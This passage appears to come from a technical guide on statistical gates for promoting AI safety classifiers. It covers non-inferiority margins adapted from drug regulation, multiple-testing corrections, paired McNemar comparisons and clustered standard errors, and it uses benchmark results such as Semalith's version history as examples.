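The symbols describe true performance, which a test can only estimate. How strict each statistical test must be depends on whether the gate joins its conditions with "and" or "or".

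If a candidate must meet every condition, the team can test each one at the full 5% level. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. A candidate that should fail violates at least one condition, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing that condition's test. Its chance of passing all the tests is therefore also at most 5%, however many conditions there are and whether or not their errors are related.

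*Biomarker-guided duration of antibiotic treatment in children*, the statistical plan for the BATCH trial, counts the biomarker-guided approach as successful only if it shortens intravenous treatment and is non-inferior on safety. The plan does not correct for having two tests.

If passing any one test is enough for promotion, each extra test gives a bad candidate another chance to pass. With ten independent tests at a 5% significance level and no true improvement, the chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Running ten tests at 0.5% each keeps the chance of any false win to at most 5%, even when the tests' errors are related.

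The rule with margins requires every measurement to avoid a large loss and at least one to show a gain. Each test that rules out a large loss can use a 5% significance level, because all of them must pass. The tests for a gain need the correction because passing any one is enough, so with three measurements each uses about 1.7%. If the team names overall recall in advance as the measurement that must improve, there is only one test for a gain, and it can use the full 5%. Naming the measurement also prevents a tiny improvement on a minor one from justifying a release.

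These limits can be very cautious. A candidate exactly at the margin on three independent measurements would pass all three tests about once in 8,000 attempts. *A Direct Approach to Simultaneous Tests of Superiority and Noninferiority* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier simulations in which most methods for this rule were very conservative. Each added condition also makes it harder for a good candidate to pass, so the team needs more test items.

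### Spotify's rule

Spotify uses a similar rule for experiments in which some users get a changed version of the app. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, it recommends releasing a change only if four conditions hold:

1. At least one "success" metric is significantly better.
2. Every "guardrail" metric is significantly non-inferior, which means that any loss is within its margin.
3. No metric is significantly worse.
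4. No check finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as an unexpected split of users between the two versions.

The researchers simulated the rule 100,000 times in each of several settings, with five success metrics and five guardrails. When nothing had truly improved and the success metrics were independent, uncorrected tests gave a false success 23% of the time. When the success metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the rate fell to 6%. Without corrections, useless changes passed the full rule up to 11.3% of the time. With the recommended corrections, they passed at most 4.5% of the time.

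Most of this applies to classifiers too, though experiments on a music app involve different harms. The fault check could confirm that both classifiers returned a readable verdict on every test item. The third condition is less suitable for a safety gate, because "not significantly worse" is easy to satisfy with a small test set. Schultzberg and colleagues admit that it provides no evidence that a metric has held steady, and they chose it partly because it doesn't require experimenters to set another margin. On a very large test set, a harmless loss well inside the margin can be statistically significant and block the release. A safety team should use non-inferiority tests for the measurements that matter, and report significant losses within the margin without letting them block the release.

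### Several baselines

A team may compare the candidate with the incumbent, an older version and two outside classifiers, and could require it to beat all four. This is another "and" rule, so each comparison can use the 5% level. But one strong outside classifier can then block a real improvement on the incumbent, leaving users with the incumbent even though the candidate is better.

A candidate should usually have to beat the incumbent and do no worse than a set margin below the other baselines. The incumbent matters most because the candidate would replace it, while the other baselines guard against a slow decline or an unusually weak incumbent. If an outside classifier is much better than the candidate, the company should consider adopting that classifier instead.

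The rule must specify the required comparisons before the test begins. *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials* reports a US Food and Drug Administration warning about trials that switch between non-inferiority and superiority claims. Switching adds no risk when there is one treatment and one outcome, but it can raise the rate of false claims when there are several treatments or outcomes. Trials usually compare several new treatments with one control, whereas a promotion test compares one candidate with several baselines. In both, choosing among many comparisons after seeing the results makes it more likely that a chance result will be mistaken for a real one.

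A third approach combines the best score on each measurement into an imaginary baseline, which real classifiers may be unable to match. Semalith reached 99.5% recall on the prompt-injection test HackaPrompt, and Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.754 on WildGuardMix, but neither came close to matching both scores. The problem is worse if one baseline flags nearly everything. Addagada reports that Meta's PromptGuard had almost perfect recall on prompt-injection tests but wrongly flagged 96% of the harmless prompts in AgentHarm, a test set for AI agents. An imaginary baseline would combine PromptGuard's recall with another classifier's false positive rate, which would require a result that nobody has achieved.

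Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to select one that is too high by chance. If five baselines all have a true recall of 90% and each is tested on its own 2,000 prompts, the best score will be about 0.8 percentage points too high on average. An imaginary baseline that combines the highest scores is therefore a poor condition for release, though it is useful as a development target.

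### When the result is unresolved

The invented candidate shows when a gate must return its third verdict, "unresolved". Suppose the two classifiers disagree on 130 of the harmful prompts, 70 of the harmless requests and 16 of the prompts in other languages. The table gives the resulting 90% confidence intervals, which leave a 5% risk on each side. The margins are illustrative.

| Measurement | Change, in points | 90% interval | Largest acceptable loss | Verdict |
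|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +1.5 | +0.6 to +2.4 | 1 | Pass, with a gain |
| False positive rate | +0.02 | −0.008 to +0.048 | Rise of 0.05 | Pass |
| Recall outside English | −2.0 | −5.3 to +1.3 | 3 | Unresolved |

Recall outside English may have improved slightly or fallen by more than 5 points. This result would pass Spotify's "not significantly worse" condition, because the interval includes zero, but it would fail a non-inferiority test. The gate should promote the candidate only if every condition passes, reject it if any interval lies entirely beyond its margin, and otherwise return "unresolved".

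An unresolved verdict should lead to a specific action, usually collecting more test items for the uncertain measurement. The team should plan this extension in advance, because two attempts, each with a 5% risk of a false pass, could raise the total risk on that measurement to 10%. Allowing 2.5% for each attempt keeps the total to at most 5%. If the result is still unresolved after the extension, the incumbent stays.

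InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reports that Spotify considers an experiment ready for a decision only if its results support shipping, aborting or iterating. A candidate with a clear loss in one language needs iterating, through retraining, while one with an uncertain result is unresolved and needs more testing.

Someone will eventually want to override the promotion rule. Schultzberg and colleagues found that decision makers always use some information from outside the test, and advise putting as much of it as possible into the rule. For a safety classifier, the power to override should belong to a named person who did not build the candidate and who is accountable for harm to users. That person should record the reason for the override and when it expires. An urgent attack that the incumbent misses could justify releasing a candidate with inconclusive results for a few weeks, if lowering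 the incumbent's threshold doesn't help. Releasing a candidate that clearly fails on a grave category of harm should require changing the written rule for later candidates as well.

### Semalith's version history

Addagada's four versions of Semalith show how sensible changes can repeatedly reduce one weakness while worsening another. Version 1.2 added ordinary conversations to the training data, lost much of its recall on prompt injection, and was withdrawn. Version 1.3 added attacks instead. Recall on the three Mosscap levels rose from 47–58% in the first version to 79–91%, but the false positive rate on BeaverTails, a set of harmful and harmless conversations, rose from 35.0% to 47.4%. Version 1.4 added financial-services data, with mixed results.

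| Test | Version 1.3 | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 1 of 208 | 0 of 208 |
| ToxicChat, F1 | 0.624 | 0.538 |
| HEx-PHI, recall on 296 harmful prompts | 91.6% | 88.5% |
| WildGuardMix, F1 | 0.243 | 0.290 |
| BeaverTails, false positive rate | 47.4% | 44.6% |

Version 1.4 did better on ten of the preprint's 22 results, worse on eight and the same on four, so a simple count would promote it, but a gate that allowed at most a 3-point loss on ToxicChat would probably reject it. The zero false positive rate on AgentHarm, which the preprint features in its subtitle, reflects a change of one prompt, and the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. Addagada writes that version 1.4 passed all four of its "hard gates", but the preprint doesn't list their conditions.

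Addagada recommends version 1.3 for moderating conversations and version 1.4 for financial services or for agents that must rarely be blocked by mistake. A company running both kinds of service could give each its own gate, with its own measurements and margins, and promote version 1.4 only for the second kind.

Even this choice is uncertain, because the preprint gives version 1.3 an F1 of 0.624 on ToxicChat in one table and 0.220 in another. The text uses the higher figure throughout. If the lower one is correct, version 1.4 improved on ToxicChat, and the main reason for keeping version 1.3 in chat services disappears.

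## How large should the margins be?

The gate needs two kinds of number. The permitted loss, or non-inferiority margin, depends on how much harm the extra errors would do. The required gain, which is how much better the candidate must be to justify a release, depends mostly on the money and work a release takes, including retesting the software around the classifier.

The required gain can be zero, so that any improvement the test can detect counts. A larger requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because the whole confidence interval has to lie above it. The invented candidate gained 1.5 points of recall, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4, so it would fail a gate that required a gain of 1 point. Zero is usually a reasonable choice, because small gains add up over several releases.

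### Where the interval can fall

The drawing shows six possible intervals for the change in recall, in percentage points, when the permitted loss is 3 points.

```
                  -3           0
A                  |           | [=======]    pass, with a gain
B                  |     [=====|=====]        pass, no gain shown
C                  | [=======] |              pass, though worse
D          [=======|===========|===]          unresolved
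E          [=======|=======]   |              unresolved, but worse
F    [===========] |           |              reject
```

If the gate requires a gain on this measurement, only A passes. With a 3-point margin, C also passes, which surprises people because the candidate is almost certainly worse than the baseline. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes the same case among its examples, where a new drug meets the non-inferiority standard but is inferior to the old one. C is good enough if the company can accept a loss of 3 points, but if it seems wrong for C to pass, the margin is too wide.

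### Margins from daily traffic

Suppose that the company in the invented case receives 20 million harmless requests and 20,000 harmful attempts a day.

| Change | Effect per day | Incumbent's errors per day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate up 0.05 points | 10,000 more harmless requests blocked | 40,000 | 25% |
| Recall down 1 point | 200 more harmful attempts missed | 2,000 | 10% |

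The company can now judge whether 10,000 more blocked requests a day is tolerable, which is much easier than judging whether a rise of 0.05 points is. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency asks drug makers to justify a margin in a similar way, by relating it to outcomes that matter to patients and referring to earlier trials in which a difference of that size did or didn't turn out to matter. A classifier team can look at its own past releases. If an earlier rise of 0.05 points doubled the number of complaints, the margin should be smaller than that.

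Daily totals, like overall averages, can hide a large loss for a small group of users. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 harmful attempts are in languages other than English. If a company accepts up to 200 more misses a day, a new classifier could lose 20 points of recall in those languages and stay within that limit.

### What a miss costs

The company can connect the two margins by stating how many false blocks are as bad as one miss. If that number is k, a new classifier is worth having when

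k × extra harmful attempts caught > extra harmless requests blocked.

At this company, one point of recall is 200 attempts a day, so k determines how many false blocks it is worth.

| k | False blocks a day worth one point of recall | As a rise in the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.01 points |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05 points |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.5 points |

A company that considers the two losses in the earlier table equally serious has in effect chosen a ratio of 50.

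Separate margins don't enforce that ratio. Suppose a candidate truly gains 0.1 points of recall and adds 0.04 points to the false positive rate. It meets both conditions, but it catches only 20 more harmful attempts a day while blocking 8,000 more harmless requests, which is a bad trade at a ratio of 50. A candidate that catches 1,000 more and blocks 12,000 more would be an excellent trade, but it fails because its false positive rate has risen by 0.06 points. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model that probably separates the two classes better is unacceptable because one of its error rates falls outside the margin. A different threshold may let such a candidate pass. The comparison at a matched false positive rate, described earlier, guards against bad trades like the first one.

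People have good reasons to dispute the ratio. A missed insult counts the same as a missed request for help with a nerve agent. Many misses do no harm, since the main model may refuse the request anyway, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it thousands of times. Most blocked users probably rephrase and carry on, though some will have been asking how to help a suicidal friend. The company also has an interest in where the ratio is set, because annoyed customers cost it money sooner than most misses do.

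People often don't need to agree on the ratio. On the weighted score for overall recall and false positives, the invented candidate is worth having at any ratio above about 13, so someone who believes the ratio is 50 and someone who believes it is 500 can both support promoting it.

### Absolute and relative margins

A margin of 0.05 percentage points allows the false positive rate to rise by a quarter, from the incumbent's 0.20% to 0.25%. If a later incumbent had a rate of only 0.02%, the same margin would allow the rate to rise to 0.07%, three and a half times as high. A relative margin of 25% would limit that increase to 0.005 points. But at a false positive rate of 2%, it would allow 100,000 more wrongly blocked requests a day.

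A relative margin for recall should apply to the miss rate. A fall in recall from 99.5% to 98.5% is a relative loss of about 1%, but it triples the number of harmful items the classifier misses.

Absolute and relative margins can both go wrong when the baseline's error rate isn't what the team expected. *Tackling control risk problems in non-inferiority trials* gives the example of OVIVA, an antibiotic trial whose researchers expected treatment to fail in about 5% of the control group, but an interim analysis suggested 12.5%. An absolute margin of 5 points then required a failure rate below 17.5% on the new treatment, which clinicians might consider too strict. A relative margin that let the rate double would have allowed up to 25%.

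One option is to decide in advance how the margin should change with the baseline's rate. *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* proposes a "non-inferiority frontier", a curve that gives a suitable margin for each possible rate in the control group (*The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier*). A classifier team could use a very simple frontier that lets the false positive rate rise by 0.05 percentage points or a quarter of the baseline's rate, whichever is smaller. The two limits are equal at the incumbent's rate of 0.20%. At a baseline rate of 0.02%, the permitted rise would be two or three items in 50,000, so the team would need a far larger test set to check it.

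### How drug regulators choose

Drug trials use non-inferiority margins mainly because it is unethical to give patients a placebo when an effective treatment for a serious disease exists. Researchers compare the new drug with the old one, and have to infer from this that the new one is better than nothing. The FDA uses two margins:

- **M1** is the whole effect of the old drug compared with a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. A new drug that loses this much may have no effect at all.
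- **M2** is the largest loss that would be clinically acceptable. It can never be larger than M1.

The FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points. The lower confidence limit was 2.1 points, and this more cautious figure became M1. Reteplase had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. Its trial ruled out a rise in mortality of that size, and the FDA approved it.

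Choosing a margin still takes judgement, even after decades of practice. Heart trials usually require keeping half the effect, while antibiotic trials commonly allow a loss of 10 to 15 points because antibiotics work so much better than no treatment. The FDA acknowledges that practical limits influence these choices, since a heart trial that had to preserve more than half the effect would usually be too large to run. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies had objected to M2 as "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined, and that the FDA's final text offered no new definition.

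The rule of keeping half the effect doesn't work for a classifier's overall recall. Recall is zero without a classifier, so the incumbent's whole effect is 90 points, and keeping half would allow recall to fall to 45%. The EMA makes the same objection for drugs, saying that a large effect doesn't make a large loss acceptable and that a fraction of the effect isn't enough to justify a margin clinically.

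M1 is more useful when the incumbent has little effect. In the POLY-GUARD results, Llama Guard 4 caught 3.8% of the examples based on the EU AI Act. With a margin of 5 points, a classifier that caught none of them would count as no worse. A classifier's real effect can also be smaller because the main model refuses many harmful requests by itself. If the main model alone handles 95% of harmful requests safely and the incumbent raises this to 97%, a replacement that lost 1 point would give up half of the incumbent's benefit.

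The FDA prefers smaller margins where failure is irreversible, which supports a tighter limit for weapons or child exploitation than for insults. The FDA and EMA both warn that a poor trial makes two drugs look more alike than they are, which helps an inferior drug pass. A classifier test has the same fault if its prompts are so easy that every classifier catches them. The EMA considers a trial with a third group on placebo the best design scientifically, though often hard to justify ethically. A classifier team can do something similar without risk to anyone by raising the threshold on a copy of the incumbent until its recall is clearly worse than the margin allows, then checking that the gate doesn't pass the copy.

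The FDA and EMA differ on whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow one for a drug with fewer side effects. The EMA doesn't accept assumed advantages as a reason, and prefers to weigh them after the trial has demonstrated them. The EMA's position is safer for classifiers, because a team that expects its candidate to be faster could otherwise use that expectation to justify more misses.

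### AILuminate's grades

AI safety already has a working example of a relative margin. AILuminate is a benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons that grades chat systems by the share of their answers that violate a safety standard. It grades whole systems instead of classifiers, but it also compares each one with a baseline. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, give the scale:

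| Grade | Share of answers that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons takes the reference rate from the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. It uses the worse of the two scores, so at least two such systems always earn a Good or better. MLCommons still publishes this scale, and its official test uses 12,000 private prompts per language. On MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which also reports ordinary safety grades, no system was Excellent and three were Very Good.

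AILuminate's band for "Good" is far too wide for a promotion gate. If a candidate missed 1.5 times as many harmful attempts as the hypothetical incumbent, recall would fall from 90% to 85% and another 1,000 attempts would get through each day. A broad band is better suited to showing buyers roughly how products compare, which is one of AILuminate's purposes.

Labelling errors also distort the ratios behind this scale. The automated evaluator rarely misses a violation but wrongly marks many safe answers as violations. Ghosh and colleagues expect this to have much less effect on the grades because the reference system's score has the same bias. But false alarms added to both scores pull their ratio towards 1. Suppose a system violates the standard in 3% of answers and the reference in 1%, and the evaluator also marks 2% of safe answers as violations. The measured rates are about 4.9% and 3.0%,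 so the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7 and the grade rises from Poor to Fair. The difference between the two rates hardly changes, which is a good reason to use an absolute margin when the labels are unreliable.

### Margins set from noise

A team can set the permitted loss equal to the noise in the baseline's score and pass any candidate that scores within that range. This is tempting because the team then doesn't have to justify the margin in terms of harm. For a baseline with 90% recall on n prompts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n) on each side.

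| Harmful prompts in the test | Margin equal to the noise | Extra misses a day at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.4 points | 83 |
| 2,000 | 1.3 points | 263 |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 832 |
| 50 | 8.3 points | 1,663 |

The gate permits more real harm as the test gets smaller. A team could get a weak candidate through more easily by testing it on only 50 prompts, where a true loss of 8.3 points would pass about half the time. The permitted loss rises twentyfold from the first row to the last, but the users are the same, so a greater tolerance for misses can't justify the increase.

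The method is also unfair to careful teams if the gate requires the whole interval to clear the margin. When each classifier has its own test set and the gate uses a 90% interval, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline would pass about 40% of the time. Testing on more prompts wouldn't raise that rate, because the margin shrinks as fast as the interval does. Noise from any source already affects the verdict through the width of the interval, so it shouldn't also set the margin.

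Engineers can fairly object that a margin smaller than the test can measure would keep blocking good candidates and leave users with the incumbent's errors. With 200 non-English prompts and 16 disagreements, the interval extends about 3.3 points on each side. If the permitted loss were 1 point, a candidate would have to catch five more of the 200 prompts than the incumbent to show that it was at most 1 point worse.

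Before the test, the team can write down the loss it can accept and the smallest loss the test could rule out if the candidate were equal to the baseline. If the second is larger, the team should collect more prompts. When it can't, the EMA's advice for drug trials applies. The agency writes that "it is not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin", and that researchers should acknowledge that they can't demonstrate the expected standard. For a classifier, the verdict is then "unresolved", because widening the margin to get a pass would hide the risk. The person with the power to override the gate may still release the candidate, but has to record how large the loss could be.

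### The margins for the invented candidate

The invented company can now replace the illustrative margins with ones that it has justified.

| Measurement | Condition | Largest permitted harm per day |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | Any gain, with the whole interval above zero | None |
| False positive rate | Rise of less than 0.05 points | 10,000 more blocked requests |
| Recall outside English | Loss of less than 3 points | 30 more misses among 1,000 attempts |

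The earlier allowance for a 1-point drop in overall recall is no longer needed, because the gate now requires a gain. The other two margins each allow about a quarter more errors than the incumbent makes: the false positive rate may rise from 0.20% to 0.25%, and the miss rate outside English from 12% to 15%. A company guarding against more serious harms could reasonably choose smaller margins.

The new margins leave the candidate's verdicts unchanged. Recall outside English is still unresolved, and the candidate could have up to 53 more misses a day there. The 200 prompts are slightly too few to show that even a candidate equal to the incumbent is within the 3-point margin, because the candidate's interval would typically reach down to −3.3. Adding prompts will narrow the interval, but the margin should stay at 3 points.

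## Why are baseline scores noisy, and how should the comparison allow for it?

The incumbent baseline has frozen weights, but its 90.0% recall is only an estimate from 2,000 prompts. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the exact items in a test set from accuracy on the much larger population of similar items. A company needs the second, because its users will write new requests. That figure is less certain, so two models can differ clearly on the test items without differing clearly on the population.

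Much of current practice comes from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), written at Anthropic. The paper treats test items as a random sample from an unseen population and applies standard statistical formulas used in other sciences. Miller wrote about question-and-answer tests of language models, but the formulas need only a score for each item, so they also work for safety classifiers.

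Collecting more test items reduces some kinds of noise and does nothing about others.

| Source of noise | Do more items reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the team happened to collect | Yes | Comparing the classifiers item by item |
| Verdicts that vary between runs | Yes | Averaging several runs |
| Disputes over individual labels | Yes | A second review |
| A bias that all the labellers share | No | Labellers with different backgrounds |
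| Changes of prompt, parser or software | No | Running both classifiers on the same setup |
| Silent changes to a hosted service | No | Resending a fixed set of items |
| The random seed used in training | No | Training several times |

### Noise that more items reduce

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of noise from the choice of questions. One model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, the second isn't reliably better, because a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move either score by about 5 points.

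Rerunning the test can't reveal the noise that comes from the choice of prompts, since every run uses the same ones. Suppose the incumbent always flags 85% of harmful prompts, never flags 5%, and flags the other 10% half the time. Its recall on 2,000 prompts varies between runs with a standard error (the typical size of a random error) of about 0.35 points. The full standard error, which includes the choice of prompts, is 0.67 points. A team that measured noise only by rerunning the test would think its score was almost twice as precise as it is.

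Wang found that when language models answer questions, variation in a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to a comparison than the choice of questions does. A classifier that returns one word or one score should vary less. If it gives a probability for the word "unsafe", the team can compare that probability with the threshold directly, which removes the randomness of generating text. A classifier that writes out its reasoning first may need several runs per item, and the team should average the verdicts. A majority vote would measure a different classifier unless the service also takes a vote.

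Setting the temperature to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely next word, isn't a reliable way to remove noise. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour. Some variation also remains at zero. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure still moved results by up to nine points.

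Labels are noisy because many items are debatable. Messing had three AI models judge 141 chatbot answers to prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. They agreed on most answers, but disputes over particular ones accounted for 43.9% of the total variance. The wording of the judges' instructions and the temperature each accounted for less than 5%. An ordinary standard error, which doesn't account for these disputes, was 43% too small. With other trios of judges, the disputes made up 28% to 61% of the variance, and human labellers might disagree more or less. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a framework for checking how reliable such judges are.

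### Errors that remain with more items

Adding test prompts makes a persistent error more misleading, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. Suppose a fault in the test adds 1 point to the candidate's apparent gain, and the standard error of the gain is 0.63 points. A 95% interval would contain the true gain only about 65% of the time. With ten times as many prompts, it would almost never contain it. Messing's simulations show the same pattern.

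Wrong labels can also bias the scores. If 2% of the prompts labelled harmful are really harmless and a classifier correctly passes them, its measured recall will be about 2 points too low, however large the test set is. Most of that error cancels when the team compares two classifiers on the same items, but not when it checks recall against an absolute floor.

Small changes in evaluation code can affect scores more than switching models does. Semalith sorts prompts into 22 classes, 11 of which cover financial topics such as mortgages and insurance. The original evaluation code counted all 11 as harmful. When Addagada corrected this, the same model's false positive rate fell by 24% on average, and its F1 on ToxicChat rose by 10.5 points, more than the 8.6-point difference between versions 1.3 and 1.4 on that test.

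*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five safety classifiers with seven prompt templates each. Accuracy varied by 1.0 point for Qwen3Guard, but by 20.7 points for the smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma. The parser also couldn't read 13–21% of the outputs from NVIDIA's Nemotron. Counting unreadable outputs as "harmful" could therefore give a very different recall from counting them as "harmless". The gate should treat them the same way the live service does.

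Unannounced changes to a hosted classifier can be large. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a public set of about 100,000 prompts with Perspective API, a hosted toxicity classifier. The number of prompts rated toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in 2023. They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models on the public benchmark HELM, where older entries still had their original scores. One model moved from 35th place to 23rd although its text hadn't changed.

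Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that such benchmarks keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. A promotion team can send the same few hundred items to each hosted baseline before every test. If the new verdicts differ from the stored ones by more than the usual variation between runs, the stored results for that baseline are out of date.

The random seed, which sets the random choices made during training, matters only when the team wants to judge a training recipe. A company releases one set of weights, so it doesn't need to know how another seed would have turned out. But if the team wants to know whether adding Yoruba examples helps in general, it should train several models with them and several without, because it can't separate the effect of the examples from luck by comparing a single pair. There are few published measurements of how much the seed affects safety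 classifiers. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) cites earlier work on other classifiers, where random differences in the data and the choice of training settings mattered a lot and the random starting weights mattered little.

### Comparing the classifiers item by item

The candidate caught 1,830 of the 2,000 harmful prompts and the incumbent caught 1,800. The certainty of this gain depends on how often the two classifiers disagreed, which the totals don't show.

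| | Incumbent caught it | Incumbent missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate caught it | 1,735 | 95 |
| Candidate missed it | 65 | 105 |

The classifiers agree on 1,840 prompts, so the gain of 30 comes entirely from the 160 on which they disagree. The candidate alone caught 95 of these, and the incumbent alone caught the other 65. The interval is slightly wider than in the earlier illustration because there are more disagreements than the 130 assumed there.

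A paired comparison uses this item-by-item information. The general formula for its variance, the square of the standard error, is

variance of the difference = variance of candidate's score + variance of incumbent's score − 2 × covariance.

The covariance is positive when both classifiers tend to find the same prompts easy or hard, as they usually do, and subtracting it makes the result more precise. For yes-or-no verdicts, the formula becomes

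standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

where b is the number of prompts that only the candidate caught, c is the number that only the incumbent caught, and n is the total. With b = 95, c = 65 and n = 2,000, the standard error is 0.63 points. The 95% interval for the gain of 1.5 points is 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.63, or about 0.3 to 2.7, so the candidate has very probably improved.

If the team treated the two scores as independent, it would leave out the covariance and get a standard error of 0.92 points. The interval would run from −0.3 to 3.3, which includes zero, so the result would be unclear. The paired analysis gives a clear result using the same prompts.

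McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements are split too unevenly to be chance. Its statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), which here is 30² / 160, or 5.6. If the classifiers were equally good, a value at least this high would occur about 2% of the time. The test doesn't show how large the gain is or whether a loss stays within a margin, so the gate should use the interval and report McNemar's test beside it.

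Young's results show why comparing two separate intervals can mislead. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 85.3% (interval 83.4% to 87.1%) and WildGuard's was 82.8% (80.8% to 84.8%). The intervals overlap, but McNemar's test found a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). If that is right, the two models disagreed on no more than about 120 of the 1,445 prompts.

These formulas become unreliable when there are few disagreements. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* below) warns that standard error bars are usually far too narrow on small test sets. For the 200 prompts outside English, the team can use an exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. The candidate won 6 of the 16 disagreements and the incumbent 10. Sixteen fair tosses would split at least that unevenly about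 45% of the time.

Pairing also reduces the work of checking labels. A wrong label on a prompt where the classifiers agree hardly affects the difference between their scores, so the team can review the 160 prompts where the classifiers disagree instead of all 2,000. Suppose reviewers decide that 20 of the 95 prompts caught only by the candidate were harmless, along with 5 of the 65 caught only by the incumbent. The gain would then fall to about 0.8 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.9, and the candidate would no longer meet the condition on recall. The reviewers shouldn't know which classifier flagged each prompt, since that could influence their decisions.

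### Stored scores and stored predictions

Many teams keep only a baseline's final score, such as 90.0%, and compare each candidate with it as if it were exact. This ignores the luck in which prompts the baseline was tested on. If the baseline and the candidate used different sets of 2,000 prompts, the true standard error of the difference would be 0.92 points, but the team would calculate 0.62 from the candidate's score alone. A candidate no better than the baseline would then appear better about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

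When both classifiers used the same prompts, the mistake can be harmless by coincidence. Wang found that for language models the paired standard error is often close to the standard error of one model's score. In the invented case, the two are 0.63 and 0.62. A team can't rely on this, because the paired standard error depends on how often the classifiers disagree, which can't be worked out from a single stored percentage.

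The team should store the baseline's result on every item. Each record should include the classifier's raw output, its score and verdict, the current label, the software versions, the date and, if the item is a variant, the original prompt. With the raw output, the team can correct a parser without running the model again, and with the score it can try another threshold.

The team should still rerun the baseline beside each candidate so that both use the same software and hardware. A change in either is then less likely to be mistaken for a difference between the models. Addagada did this for Semalith and Llama Guard 3, using the same files, graphics card and numerical precision for both. Comparing the new baseline run with the stored one also shows whether the baseline's behavior has changed. If a classifier that should always give the same verdict on the same item now gives a different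 one on 40 items, the team has to find the cause before it can trust the comparison.

Evaluators can also check the gate by entering the incumbent as its own candidate. There is no true difference to detect, so if the gate repeatedly shows a gain, the test is faulty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

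### Groups of related prompts

All these calculations assume the prompts are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption, because their writers rephrase or translate one request several times, or put different requests into the same jailbreak template. If a classifier misses one of these prompts, it will probably miss related ones.

Suppose the 2,000 harmful prompts are really ten variants of each of 200 originals. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent prompts is

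2,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 2,000 / 5.5 ≈ 364.

With no correlation the set would be worth the full 2,000 prompts, and with perfect correlation it would be worth only 200.

The uncertainty in a comparison depends on the correlation of the differences between the two classifiers. If that correlation is also 0.5, the standard error of the gain rises from 0.63 to about 1.48 points. The 95% interval becomes −1.4 to 4.4, which includes zero, so the improvement is no longer clear.

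The team can calculate the clustered standard error from its test results, without guessing the correlation. It scores each prompt 1 if only the candidate caught it, −1 if only the incumbent did, and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the average score from each prompt's score, adds up the results within each group and squares each group's total. To get the clustered standard error, it adds these squares, takes the square root of the sum and divides by the number of prompts. On real tests of single models, Miller found clustered standard errors between 1.10 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. The ratio was 1.88 for a set of maths problems translated into several languages, so clustering could also matter for a multilingual safety test made by translation.

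These formulas are easy to automate. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, and notes that every method it implements is decades old.

Clustered standard errors work poorly when there are few groups. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* recommends hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the variation within and between groups together. On tests of AI agents, these models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as estimates from resampling whole groups. AISI offers software called HiBayES for fitting such models. Hierarchical models require more assumptions and statistical skill, so a team with hundreds of groups can reasonably use clustered standard errors instead.

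### F1 and recall at a fixed false positive rate

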